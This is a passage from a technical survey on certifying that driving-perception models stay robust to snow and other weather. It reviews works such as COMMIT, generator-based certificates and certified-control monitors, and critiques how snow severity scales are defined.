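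They also learned a set from real photographs of a thousand scenes, each under 25 different lightings. A photographer can get matching images of a scene by switching lamps on and off while the camera stays in place, but such images are much harder to obtain for snow.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses the same type of generator but replaces smoothing with a deterministic proof. It joins the generator and classifier, as GCert later did, and uses the Marabou verifier to check whether any latent list in the ball leads to a wrong label.

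The generator's last layer was an obstacle because most image generators end in an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values within the permitted range, whereas Marabou works with functions made of straight pieces. Wu and colleagues first enclose each S-curve loosely between two straight lines. If Marabou proves the property for this enclosure, the property also holds for the real network. If Marabou finds a counterexample, they check whether the real curve passes through it. If it doesn't, they add a bent line that excludes the false counterexample and run Marabou again. This tightens the enclosure only around the curves that need it, which matters because generating a CIFAR-10 image involves 3,072 curves.

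They took the first 100 correctly classified images for each effect. The columns show how many they certified at three latent limits.

| Effect on CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Fog was the hardest of the four, and at a limit of 0.5 its proofs took over four minutes on average. The limits are again hard to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues point out, their scale depends on both the image and the generator. With the same classifier, the average limit they could prove for fog was 0.287 with one generator and 0.194 with another. The ball is also centred on a typical altered image, which may not be the clear one, so a latent limit isn't a certified radius around the clear image.

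Wu and colleagues call it an obvious limitation that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They respond that when a proof fails because of a real counterexample, the verifier returns the image, so an engineer can decide whether the classifier misread a plausible foggy scene or the generator produced an unrealistic one. In the second case, the generator needs more training data. This is useful for development, but a successful proof leaves no image to inspect, so an unrealistic or incomplete fog model goes unnoticed.

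Training with generated images also makes proofs easier. On handwritten digits, the share certified at a limit of 0.1 rose from 62.4% with ordinary training to 86.6% with the method that trains on random generator settings. Robey, who worked on both the training method and the verification, distinguishes his group's deterministic guarantees from the probabilistic ones of smoothing, as Yuan and colleagues also do.

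### The record for snow

Snow appears throughout this literature, but mostly in introductions. Wu and colleagues show a street sign under increasing snow to explain why some effects have no simple formula, but they then certify robustness to fog, not snow.

| Work | Part that snow plays | Certified range of snow |
|---|---|---|
| *TSS* | test images at the highest severity | none |
| Wong and Kolter | very probably one of 12 combined effects, on CIFAR-10 | none for snow alone |
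| GSmooth | opening illustration | none |
| Sun and colleagues | test images that already contain snow | none; the radius measures pixel noise |
| Wu and colleagues | illustration with a street sign | none |
| GCert | none in the driving experiment | none |

None of these six works gives a range of snowfall within which a perception model's output provably stays the same. The table lists only the best-known attempts, and research from 2025 and 2026 may have produced such a certificate.

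Training a GCert generator on a snow filter and running the same proof as for rain looks like the shortest route to a snow certificate, but the result would be no wider than the certificate that the fog formula already allows for a fixed pattern of flakes. The line would lead from the clear image to one particular snowy image, and the continuity penalty would push the images in between towards a blend of the two.

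## COMMIT: certifying object detection with camera and lidar

The certificates described so far cover one output per image, such as a label or a steering angle. A car in traffic also needs to know which objects surround it and how far away they are. *COMMIT*, a 2025 AAAI paper by Huang, Chu and colleagues, certifies detectors that combine a camera image with lidar points and draw three-dimensional boxes around objects. To their knowledge, this is the first certificate for such fusion systems. It covers rotation and shifting of the car ahead, not weather. But snow disturbs camera and lidar together, so a snow certificate for a real vehicle would have to solve many of the same problems.

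### Finding the car and placing its box

A detector can miss the car ahead, or it can find the car and put the box in the wrong place. COMMIT therefore has two guarantees, each for every rotation or distance in a chosen range:

- the detector reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8;
- the reported box overlaps the true box by at least a chosen value, here 0.5.

The overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. If a box 4 m long is correct except for an error of e metres in its distance, the overlap is (4 − e)/(4 + e). An error of 1 m gives 0.6, and an error of 1.33 m gives 0.5. A detector can therefore meet a threshold of 0.5 while placing the car ahead more than a metre too far away.

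The second guarantee uses the true box, so a consistently wrong detection can't be certified, whereas a classifier that reliably labels a cyclist "pole" can be. Neither guarantee limits false alarms, so a detector that finds the car but also reports a nonexistent lorry satisfies both.

### Medians instead of averages

COMMIT smooths the detector by adding random noise to the pixels and the lidar coordinates. It then takes the median, rather than the average, of the confidence scores and of each of the seven numbers that describe a box (three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading). A few outlying boxes can shift an average a long way but hardly affect a median.

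As in ordinary smoothing, a small change in the input can move the result only a little. For the confidence score, the new median is at least as high as the old result at the percentile

q = Φ(−√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²))

Here Mx is the largest change in the image, measured as pixel distance, and Mp is the largest change in the lidar points. σx and σp are the standard deviations of the noise in each sensor. Φ, the normal distribution function, converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

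As an invented example, suppose both standard deviations are 0.25, Mx is 0.10 and Mp is 0.05. The square root is then 0.447, and q is about 0.33. If two-thirds of the noisy runs on the original input detect the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, the median confidence on the changed input is also at least 0.8.

For the overlap, the same argument gives lower and upper limits for each of the seven numbers. Huang and colleagues then combine the smallest possible shared volume with the largest possible total volume. This combination may describe a box the detector never produces, so the bound can be much too pessimistic.

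### From small steps to a whole range

Turning a car by 30° changes too many pixels for one certificate to cover. Huang and colleagues therefore join many small certificates, as Li and colleagues did for rotated images in *TSS*. They divide the rotation range from −30° to 30° into 600 steps of 0.1°, and the distance range from 10 m to 15 m into 500 steps of 0.01 m. For each step, they run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the input at one end, then use the formula to cover the rest of the step.

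COMMIT sets the total risk of a sampling error at 5% per scene. Dividing this risk among 600 steps leaves each with about 1 in 12,000, which requires a wide safety margin. In the example above, q corresponds to roughly the 327th-lowest of the 1,000 confidence scores, but the margin lowers the bound to about the 270th. A 5% risk is still lenient for a car, at 50 times the usual 0.1%.

The formula needs the largest change anywhere within a step, but a step contains infinitely many images, so nobody can compute them all. In the preprint *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) assume that within a small enough step, no two inputs differ by more than the inputs at its two ends. They concede that this is hard to prove and offer a numerical check instead. They drew random pairs of images within small intervals, and no pair differed by more than the images at the interval's two ends.

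For rotation, the intervals in this check were 0.06° wide, narrower than the certificate's 0.1° steps. The plots also show only image distances, although lidar is more likely to be a problem. As a car turns, a laser beam that barely touched its edge can suddenly miss it and hit a wall 20 m behind. The guarantee for the whole range therefore depends on an untested assumption about lidar as well as on the samples.

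### Sixty-two scenes in a simulator

Huang and colleagues trained the detectors on 3,500 frames from one town in CARLA, a driving simulator, then built 62 scenes for rotation and 62 for shifting. The scenes use 15 positions in that town and vary the colour of the car ahead and the presence of buildings and pedestrians. The camera images are only 64 by 87 pixels.

MonoCon uses only the camera, and SECOND uses only lidar. CLOCs, FocalsConv and MVX-Net combine the two. All five scored 100% on the simulator's unaltered test frames, although MonoCon scores only 19% on the corresponding task in KITTI, a dataset recorded on real roads. The simulated scenes are evidently much easier than real traffic.

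The table gives the share of scenes with a certificate over the full range.

| Detector | Sensors | Found, ±30° | Overlap 0.5, ±30° | Found, 10–15 m | Overlap 0.5, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.81% | 0% | 27.42% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.00% | 53.23% | 61.29% | 48.39% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | both | – | 0% | 85.48% | 0% |

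The dash replaces a printed value of 99.71%, which is probably a misprint. No whole number of scenes out of 62 gives that percentage, and a valid certified rate can't exceed the 93.55% of scenes in which the same detector found the car under attack.

For rotation, the best detection and overlap results come from different detectors. FocalsConv is certified to detect the turning car in every scene but has no overlap guarantee in any. CLOCs has an overlap guarantee in just over half the scenes and is certified to detect the car in only half. A buyer who read "100% certified detection" might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the certificate also covers the car's location. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can give a false sense of security to users who don't know such details.

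Some of the zeros reflect loose bounds. MVX-Net kept an overlap of at least 0.5 in every rotation scene under attack, yet none of those scenes was certified. FocalsConv did fail. For every scene, a search in steps of 0.01° found a rotation within ±15° that broke the overlap requirement.

Other zeros depend on the confidence threshold. SECOND has no detection certificates at a threshold of 0.8, but for the full range of rotations, 62.9% of scenes are certified at 0.5 and all of them at 0.2. It still detects the car, but with low confidence. Lowering the threshold would probably also produce more false alarms, which COMMIT doesn't count.

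### How much a second sensor helps

Huang and colleagues conclude that certification for fusion is at most 48.39% higher than for a single sensor. This figure is the overlap result for shifting over 10 to 15 m, where CLOCs reaches 48.39% and both single-sensor detectors have zero. But their tables contain larger gaps. For rotation, CLOCs leads by 53.23 percentage points in overlap. For shifting, the percentage of scenes in which MVX-Net finds the car is 58 points higher than MonoCon's.

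Fusion can also reduce the share of scenes that have a certificate. For rotations up to 20°, the lidar-only detector SECOND has an overlap certificate in every scene, while CLOCs, which also uses the camera, has one in 69.35%. For the full shifting range, the fusion detector FocalsConv has no detection certificate in any scene, while the camera alone has one in 27.42%. Huang and colleagues suspect that FocalsConv relies heavily on image features. They conclude that the way a detector combines its sensors also affects robustness.

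A second sensor can still be useful because the camera and lidar detectors failed for different reasons, so each sensor could make up for the other. MonoCon, the camera detector, missed a car whose colour resembled a puddle and distant trees, while SECOND, the lidar detector, had trouble with cars close to benches or grass.

### The cost of 600,000 runs

One rotation certificate takes 600 × 1,000 = 600,000 runs of the detector, and one shifting certificate takes 500,000. If each run took 50 milliseconds, an invented but plausible figure, the rotation certificate for one scene would take more than eight hours. Huang and colleagues reply that certification happens before the car goes on the road, but the smoothed detector also has to run in the car. With 100 runs per frame and 20 frames a second, it would need 2,000 runs a second.

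The number of runs rises steeply with each additional parameter. Certifying rotation and distance together at the same resolution would require 300 million runs across 600 × 500 combinations, or about 174 days at 50 milliseconds per run. Certifying snowfall with separate parameters for density, flake size and wind would be impractical.

In *Certified Robustness in Automated Driving Perception*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) review certificates for camera and lidar data and consider randomized smoothing a good compromise between certified accuracy and computation. They want future work to reduce the number of samples, and they expect that certified fusion may withstand attacks on several sensors with a certified accuracy above 60%. In COMMIT, some detectors exceed 60% for finding the car over the full ranges, but none does for placing its box.

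### What snow would add

COMMIT needs only the output of a weather transformation, not its formula, so Huang and colleagues expect it to extend to any change that a set of parameters fully determines. Uniform fog is one such change, at least for the camera, because the image changes smoothly with the fog's density.

The lidar part of the proof would not hold in snow. If a flake 3 m away reflects a beam that would otherwise have reached a wall at 30 m, one point in the lidar data moves by 27 m. If the coordinates are in metres, this is 108 times the standard deviation of 0.25 that Huang and colleagues used for rotation. With 1,000 samples per step and their risk setting, the formula can't cover a change of more than about 2.35 standard deviations. Smaller steps in severity don't help, because the point moves the full 27 m as soon as the flake appears.

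Snow can also absorb or scatter a beam so strongly that nothing comes back, leaving the lidar data with one point fewer. The proof does not cover this case because it treats the data as a list of fixed length and cannot measure the distance between lists of different lengths. A certificate that limits the number of changed, added and missing points would suit snow better than one that limits how far all the points move.

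Camera and lidar errors in snow have a common cause. Suppose each sensor misses a pedestrian in 10% of snowy frames. Both would miss her in 1% of frames if the misses were independent, but in 10% if the same dense flurry caused them all. COMMIT doesn't assume independence, because one parameter changes both inputs and the formula adds both effects. But for this to work in snow, a simulator would have to apply the same snowfall to both sensors, including any slush that covers them at once.

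The lack of a limit on false alarms also matters more in snow, because a cloud of flakes mistaken for an obstacle could make the car brake hard on an icy road.

### A guarantee about the average miss

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a more modest aim that real photographs can support. It examines camera detectors with a separate confidence threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand. The thresholds bound the expected share of missed objects, and the paper reports the false alarms that result. The images come from DAWN, a collection of real traffic scenes in bad weather.

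Such a bound avoids the question of whether simulated snow looks real, but it concerns an average over many images, so the detector could still miss one particular pedestrian at every snow strength. It also groups all snow into one category, so a threshold tuned on light snow carries no guarantee for a blizzard. Weather categories also leave out conditions such as darkness. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes had their largest loss, up to 62.90%, at night.

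### From a certified prediction to the vehicle

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) connects a certified prediction to a vehicle controller. A network classifies the weather or the road surface from a camera frame. Each class corresponds to a range of cornering stiffness, which describes how much sideways force the tyres produce at a small slip angle. The controller then sets the speed and steers to keep the car in the centre of its lane.

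| Predicted weather | Cornering stiffness (thousand newtons per radian) |
|---|---|
| Sunny | 80–120 |
| Light rain | 60–80 |
| Heavy rain | 40–60 |
| Snow | 20–40 |

The proof shows that as long as the pixel changes stay within the certified radius, the car's position and heading relative to the lane deviate from ideal behaviour by less than a fixed limit, and the control remains stable. To show that the car stays in its lane, an engineer would still have to compute that limit and compare it with the free space on either side. The proof doesn't cover braking for obstacles.

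Yang and colleagues allow the label to change as long as the mistake is safe. They count mistaking heavy rain for snow as safe because it only makes the car slower, but mistaking heavy rain for sunshine is unsafe. Allowing safe mistakes can enlarge the certified radius. In an invented example with σ = 0.5, 55% of the noisy copies are classified as "heavy rain", 35% as "snow" and 8% as "light rain". The ordinary radius is 0.13, because "snow" is the second most common label. If "snow" counts as safe, the most common unsafe label is "light rain", and the radius grows to 0.38.

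This argument has a gap because the controller's proof requires the true stiffness to lie within the predicted range. If the true value is 50 and the network predicts snow, the range is 20 to 40, so the condition fails even though the error is on the cautious side. One fix would be to give the controller every value from the predicted class upwards.

A second version predicts the stiffness as a number and uses medians, as COMMIT does. Larger possible pixel changes give a wider certified range of stiffness, and the controller responds by slowing down or, if necessary, stopping. The guarantee therefore holds for pixel changes of any size, provided that the error on the unaltered image has a known limit. When Yang and colleagues attacked the ordinary network, their measure of instability rose from 0 to 200 on all three image collections, but it stayed at 0 with the smoothed network.

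Weather appears in this work only as a label that determines the road's grip. The certified disturbance is pixel noise, so the proof doesn't cover snowflakes in front of the camera. The method could still be useful in bad weather. If COMMIT proved that the car ahead was between 28 and 32 m away, a controller could brake for 28 m, and a wider range in heavier snow would automatically lead to a lower speed.

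### Checking the evidence for each decision

*Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues, 2020) checks each action the main driving software proposes, instead of proving the neural network correct. The software must send evidence that the action is safe to a small, separate program called a monitor, which blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient. To continue straight ahead, for example, the software submits lidar points as evidence that the lane is clear. The lidar unit signs its data cryptographically, so the software can select points but can't fabricate them.

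This division of work suits snow because good evidence is hard to find but easy to check. A simple monitor that used all the lidar data would need a threshold for how many close points count as an obstacle. A low threshold would make the car brake for snowflakes, while a high one might miss a motorcycle. In certified control, the main software filters out the flakes, and the monitor checks only that the remaining points cover the lane without large gaps. Each point beyond the stopping distance is physical evidence that nothing blocked that beam.

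False returns therefore do no harm as long as enough other beams get through, but lost returns leave gaps that can prevent the monitor from certifying a region. In COMMIT, by contrast, a single false return can invalidate the certificate.

Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow. The monitor accepted the evidence when the lane was clear behind the confetti. They then made the main software wrongly filter out plastic cables representing fallen branches. This left a gap in the evidence, and the monitor stopped the car. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that prepared the evidence, so a formal proof of the monitor is much more realistic.

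The size of the permitted gap determines what the monitor can miss. In Chow and colleagues' example, the monitor rules out obstacles at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance from 70 miles per hour, so it can exclude a car but not a motorcycle. With the wet-road friction from the earlier stop-sign example, the stopping distance grows to about 234 m. At that distance, the same setting permits a gap 2.2 m wide, which could hide a whole car. Chow and colleagues say that a full version should require denser points at higher speeds. In winter, it would also have to account for the road's grip.

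The confetti test assumed that snow falls fairly evenly across the lane, without a white-out. In a white-out, too few beams reach beyond the stopping distance, so the monitor has to withhold certification. A second monitor, for lane markings, needs lines that are at least partly visible. It withheld certification for a faded line even in clear weather, so it might always do so on a snow-covered road.

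Frequent refusals are dangerous. Chow and colleagues consider emergency braking on an empty motorway unacceptable, and they doubt that a human driver who has stopped paying attention can take over safely. Certified control also gives drivers no warning before a trip, because the monitor checks only current evidence. Predicting how much snow will stop the car would require measuring the refusal rate at each severity of snowfall.

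## Specifying realistic snow severity

Engineers need a scale of snow severity to measure refusals at each level of snowfall or to certify a network up to a given level. Most scales in use are settings in image programs. A driver can't interpret a certificate "up to severity 0.5" until someone relates 0.5 to weather that people can see or measure.

A snow severity of 0.5 means different things in different programs. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses snow intensities of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1, so 0.5 is only slightly stronger than its mildest snow. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), a collection of driving videos with simulated disturbances, uses 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, so 0.5 is close to its second-strongest level. In GCert, 0.5 meant halfway along a generator's line.

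A developer can enlarge a certified radius without changing the network. If the program reports the square root of its old severity, snow previously rated 0.5 is rated 0.71, and the certified limit rises in the same way, although the certificate still covers the same images.

### How ImageNet-C draws snow

Much of the simulated snow in this field comes from ImageNet-C, the image-classification benchmark whose 15 corruptions Michaelis and colleagues applied to street scenes. YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, contains an adapted copy of the code, which draws snow in six steps:

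1. Draw a random number for every pixel from a bell curve.
2. Enlarge the middle of this random pattern until it fills the frame, so that dots grow into blobs.
3. Set every value below a cut-off to zero. The values that remain are the flakes.
4. Blur the flakes along a line, to suggest motion.
5. Blend the photograph with a brighter, grey copy of itself.
6. Add the flakes to the result, then add them a second time, turned by 180 degrees.

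Each level consists of seven settings, which the table lists for images more than 64 pixels wide. The last row is calculated from the mean, the spread and the cut-off. The calculation leaves out the smoothing caused by the enlargement. This smoothing lowers all five shares but keeps their order.

| Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the random values | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
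| Spread of the random values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Enlargement | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Cut-off | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Reach of the blur (pixels either way) | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Spread of the blur | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Share of the original photograph kept | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Random values above the cut-off | 9% | 16% | 12% | 16% | 16% |

Two of the settings don't change steadily from level to level. The enlargement falls, rises and falls again, leaving the blobs at level 5 smaller than those at level 1. The cut-off jumps at level 3 and then drops a little. Because a higher cut-off removes more flakes, level 3 has fewer snowy pixels than level 2, although those that remain are brighter. The grey blend stays the same or strengthens with each level and is strongest at level 5. If a network does worse at level 5 than at level 4, the washed-out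 photograph may account for more of the drop than the flakes do.

Several details of the simulated snow have no counterpart outdoors. Every flake is duplicated at the opposite point of the image. The flakes also lie in one flat layer, so snow hides a lorry 10 m away as much as one 200 m away. YAMLE's version rotates a vertical line of motion blur by 45 to 135 degrees, which should make the streaks run closer to horizontal than to vertical. YAMLE replaced the original blur routine, so the sideways snow may be an accident of the adaptation. If so, the original and YAMLE produce different snow under the same label, ImageNet-C snow at level 3.

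The effect of a severity level also depends on image size. The code has a separate table for images up to 32 pixels wide, such as those in CIFAR-10. At level 2 in that table, 2% of the random values pass the cut-off, compared with 16% in the table above. For large images, the reach of the blur is fixed in pixels, so a 25-pixel streak crosses about 11% of an image 224 pixels wide but only about 1.3% of a camera frame 1,920 pixels wide.

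### Severity two and a half

The code uses the severity level as a column number to look up settings, so requesting level 2.5 produces an error. A certificate requires settings for the levels in between, which someone has to invent.

The obvious rule is to move all seven settings in step, although the benchmark gives no reason to prefer it. Halfway between levels 2 and 3, the mean would then be 0.375 and the cut-off 0.7, and 14% of the random values would count as snow. If the mean instead rises to 0.55 before the cut-off moves, the share of snow reaches 57% on the way. If the cut-off rises to 0.9 first, the share falls to 1%, so the snow almost disappears between two snowy levels.

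Each of these pictures lies between levels 2 and 3 in the sense that every setting stays within the range between them. A proof "from level 2 to level 3" could therefore cover a nearly clear scene, a white-out or neither, depending on the path its author chose. This problem doesn't affect how an ordinary test ranks networks, because the test uses only the five listed columns.

### Levels chosen by how badly networks fail

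Zhuo and colleagues simulate snow more simply, by scattering random flakes over the image and lowering the contrast everywhere. A single intensity controls the whole effect. It has no physical unit, and it can't be a proportion because the strongest level is 1.1. The levels are also unevenly spaced, with a gap of 0.5 between the first two and 0.2 between the last two.

They chose the levels of all their corruptions "to avoid excessive performance drops", because results from networks that fail completely would be hard to interpret. That suits their aim of comparing networks with and without a repair module that predicts the current scene from earlier frames. Even so, snow cut one network's vehicle score from 33.03 to 10.26, averaged over the three levels, and another's from 46.70 to 28.11.

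Ending the severity scale at the point beyond which today's networks do too badly is circular for a certified region, because better networks would move that point. A developer who certified a network up to 1.1 could say that the certified region covered the whole benchmark, but not whether it covered the snow on a January evening in Oslo.

### Snowfall rate and snow on the road

The most natural unit for snowfall is millimetres per hour, as in weather reports. In *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) use it for falling snow and a separate scale for snow on the ground. They simulated 80,000 frames of German country roads, 60,000 of them in winter, and sorted the winter frames by what a camera can still see of the road. They then added falling snow at about 5 to 20 mm per hour, with flakes of varying size.

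The last two columns give the accuracy of two lane-detection networks trained on winter scenes. A point on a lane marking counts as correct if the network places it within five pixels of its true position.

| Snow cover | What remains visible | SCNN | UFLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | lane markings on a wet road, with white surroundings | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Medium | tyre tracks, with the outer markings partly covered | 0.90 | 0.79 |
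| High | neither markings nor asphalt | 0.75 | 0.64 |

SCNN apparently did far worse when trained without winter scenes. Its accuracy was 0.92 in summer, 0.56 in low snow and 0.04 in high snow.

Snow cover is a good basis for a severity scale because anyone can check it by looking at the road. But three classes don't form a continuous range, and their order may not match the order of difficulty. Gamerdinger and colleagues also located the lanes from roadside posts, which stay visible in deep snow. With one lidar detector, the method's 3D accuracy was 0.62 in low snow, 0.52 in medium and 0.74 in high. A certificate would be easier to state if the scale measured the percentage of the lane markings that is hidden, though someone would still have to specify which part of each line disappears first.

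A snowfall rate in millimetres per hour is ambiguous because it can refer to the depth of the fresh snow or the depth of the water it melts to. Fresh snow is very roughly ten times as deep as its meltwater, so 20 mm per hour can mean either 2 cm of new snow in an hour, which is heavy but ordinary, or 20 cm, which would close most roads.

The snowfall rate doesn't determine the image either, because the same mass of snow blocks more of the view when it falls as smaller flakes. Halving the diameter gives eight times as many flakes, each with a quarter of the cross-section, so together they block twice as much, assuming that small and large flakes have the same density and fall equally fast. If the smaller flakes fall more slowly, they stay in the air longer and block even more.

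### Counting flakes with lidar

A car could also measure snow with its own sensors. For *LiDAR-Based Snowfall Level Classification for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2024), Park, Jo and colleagues recorded lidar data in snowy parts of South Korea, Sweden and elsewhere. According to LiDAR News' *Enhancing AV Safety with LiDAR in Snowy Conditions* (2024), their software separates the snow from the rest of the scene, and they defined snowfall levels from the number of snow points, the measured snowfall and the weather forecast at the time. The software works in real time, so it can pass the current level to the driving system.

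The separation relies on a filter called LIOR, and *Design of Dust-Filtering Algorithms for LiDAR Sensors Using Intensity and Range Information* explains its two stages. The filter first selects the points with a weak reflection, because flakes reflect less light than most objects. It then removes each selected point that has too few neighbours within a fixed radius, because a flake usually floats alone, whereas a point on a dark car has other points around it.

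Unlike the output of the image programs, a lidar's snowflake count comes from real snow, but it depends on the sensor and the counting settings. A lidar that sends out twice as many beams will hit roughly twice as many flakes in the same snowfall, and changing the brightness threshold or the search radius also changes the count. The manufacturer would therefore have to calibrate every sensor model against a common reference.

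The count includes very little settled snow, because settled snow forms dense surfaces that the second stage keeps. *LiDAR-Based Long-Term Mapping in Snow-Covered Environments* notes the same bias in the wider literature on lidar filtering, which deals mainly with falling snow. A flake count may also misrank scenes by difficulty, as in the recordings of Yang and Bos.

A lidar point count is also hard to use as the parameter of a proof, because the weather transformation has to turn severity into an image, and the count doesn't determine what the camera sees. An engineer would need a simulator that produces both the lidar points and the camera image from the same simulated snowfall.

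### Physical quantities and statistics of the image

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests detectors that look for missing people in drone images. Its nine corruptions do not include snow, but its method for setting severity levels is the most careful of those compared here. Each corruption has a named quantity that must rise or fall with severity, such as image contrast for smoke or average brightness for darkness. A program measures that quantity on the same 20 images at all three levels and checks that the mean moves in the right direction, so a severity scale can be proved wrong.

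Vinaykumar and Kamasani also give the levels in physical units where they can. Their low-light images correspond to a loss of 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops of exposure, where one stop halves the light. Their smoke has an optical depth of 0.36, 0.80 and 1.39. Optical depth is the attenuation per metre in the fog formula multiplied by the distance. At the strongest level, a quarter of an object's light gets through the smoke. Readers can compare these values with measurements of real smoke, although the values are not fitted to any real incident.

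Rain was the exception because they found no usable statistic for the density of streaks. The streaks add sharp edges while the haze of distant rain softens existing ones, so overall edge sharpness can rise or fall. They had to use the program's own settings of 120, 350 and 800 streaks per million pixels.

Snow should cause the same problem, and measuring contrast would not solve it, because white flakes raise the contrast in front of a dark lorry and lower it in front of a white house. A physical quantity, such as the share of light that the flakes block over 100 m, looks more promising as a measure of severity than any statistic of the finished image.

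Conditions with similar statistics can also differ in difficulty. At the strongest level, smoke and dust left almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), but one detector found 39.1% of the people under one and only 5.8% under the other. A certificate that held down to a stated contrast would therefore also have to specify the kind of weather.

### A match with photographs of real snow

Calibration can also start from real photographs. In *CrowdCC*, a benchmark for crowd-counting networks, Hasan and Peng (2026) compared photographs labelled as snowy with clear ones to find statistics that distinguished them. For snow, they kept luminance (brightness) and saturation (strength of colour). Each of their three snow levels must stay between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real snowy photographs for both statistics.

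Each severity level is defined by eight settings. All of them increase with severity, while not all of them do in ImageNet-C. From the light level to the high one, the density of flakes rises from 600 to 950 and their size from 0.00175 to 0.00260 of the picture. If size means diameter, the total area of the flakes grows about 3.5 times. The haze increases from 0.08 to 0.17, and the nearest flakes become larger and more blurred. A value between two levels has a fairly clear meaning, since raising all eight settings together makes every part of the effect stronger.

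The match is loose, though, because a program could reach the right brightness and saturation by greying the image without adding any snowflakes. Hasan and Peng say that they check selected features of appearance, not whether networks would rank the same way in natural weather.

The percentile ranges also pose a safety problem because they leave out the most extreme tenth of values at each end. If brightness and saturation varied independently, only 64% of the real snowy photographs would lie within both ranges, and the worst blizzards would probably be among the other 36%. The photographs also show crowds, so they probably underrepresent weather severe enough to keep people indoors. A car maker could repeat the procedure with road images and use the 99th or 99.9th percentile instead of the 90th, but it would need a great many pictures of rare storms to estimate these.

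### What people can still recognise

None of these scales shows how far a certified region should extend. On that question, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that if a change in the picture doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

They measure the change by a formula for image quality instead of by the program's settings. The visual change is 0 if people can't notice the alteration or if it improves the picture. Otherwise it is

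1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, with 1 for perfect quality. About 2,000 people then judged whether altered photographs showed a car. From their answers, Hu and colleagues calculated how much visual change people tolerate for each of eight transformations.

The eight image changes included frost but not snow. People's accuracy on frosted images held up to a visual change of 0.84, and they kept to their original answers up to 0.91. A network meets the first requirement if its accuracy on frosted images within the limit is no lower than on the originals. The second requirement, which concerns unchanged answers, is more like a certified region. Hu and colleagues test both requirements on a sample of images, so a pass is evidence about the average and not a proof for each image.

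This gives a certificate a target that doesn't depend on the current state of the technology. It also adjusts to each image, because the same brightness setting in the program helps on a dark street but hurts on a snowfield, and the visual change reflects that difference.

The method has two weak points when applied to snow. VIF suits changes that behave locally like fading plus random noise, but an opaque flake in front of a brake light doesn't behave that way. People are also a doubtful standard for winter driving, since they crash more often in snow. Someone who can recognise a car in a frosted photograph, with time to look, might not brake for it in a snowstorm. A visual change of 0.84 is also no easier for a driver to picture than a severity of 0.5.

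### Classes from weather services and standards

Operators already describe a vehicle's weather limits in its operational design domain. ISO 34503, the international standard for these descriptions, includes classes of snowfall. A certificate stated in these classes would fit into the description that regulators and operators use, next to the permitted roads and speeds.

Weather services commonly grade falling snow by visibility. Snow is light if visibility is at least 1 km, moderate down to about 500 m, and heavy below that. Under the same conversion as for fog, a car 50 m ahead keeps 74% of its contrast when visibility is 500 m, but only 22% when it is 100 m, which is still graded as heavy.

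The heavy class thus begins in conditions that a good detector can probably handle and extends to a white-out, so no network could be certified for all of it. A certificate has to give a number, such as "visibility of at least 300 m", and can then mention the class for orientation. Visibility also has the problem seen with smoke and dust, since fog and snow with the same visibility look quite different to a camera.

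### Do scores in simulated snow carry over?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and real weather by testing whether the networks that do well on one also do well on the other. The networks assign a label such as "road" or "car" to every pixel, and all were trained on clear street scenes from Cityscapes. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images with ImageNet-C corruptions and on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs in snow, fog, rain and darkness.

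The result is a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | all ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

Simulated and real scores agree most closely for snow, although the simulated snow doesn't look much like real snow. ImageNet-C can therefore help someone choose between two networks for a snowy region. Agnihotri and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same comparison within a larger benchmark and treats even the weak correlations as support for using simulated images. That is too generous for fog, where the simulated scores explain only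 about 12% of the variation in the real ones.

The correlation of 0.867 does not calibrate the severity scale. Suppose three networks score 60, 50 and 40 in simulated snow and 70, 68 and 66 in real snow. The correlation is 1, but the simulation greatly exaggerates the differences between the networks and gives all three lower scores than they get in real snow. A high correlation is therefore compatible with the wide gap between real and simulated snow in the earlier detection tests. Some of the correlation may also arise because strong networks tend to score well on any set of street images.

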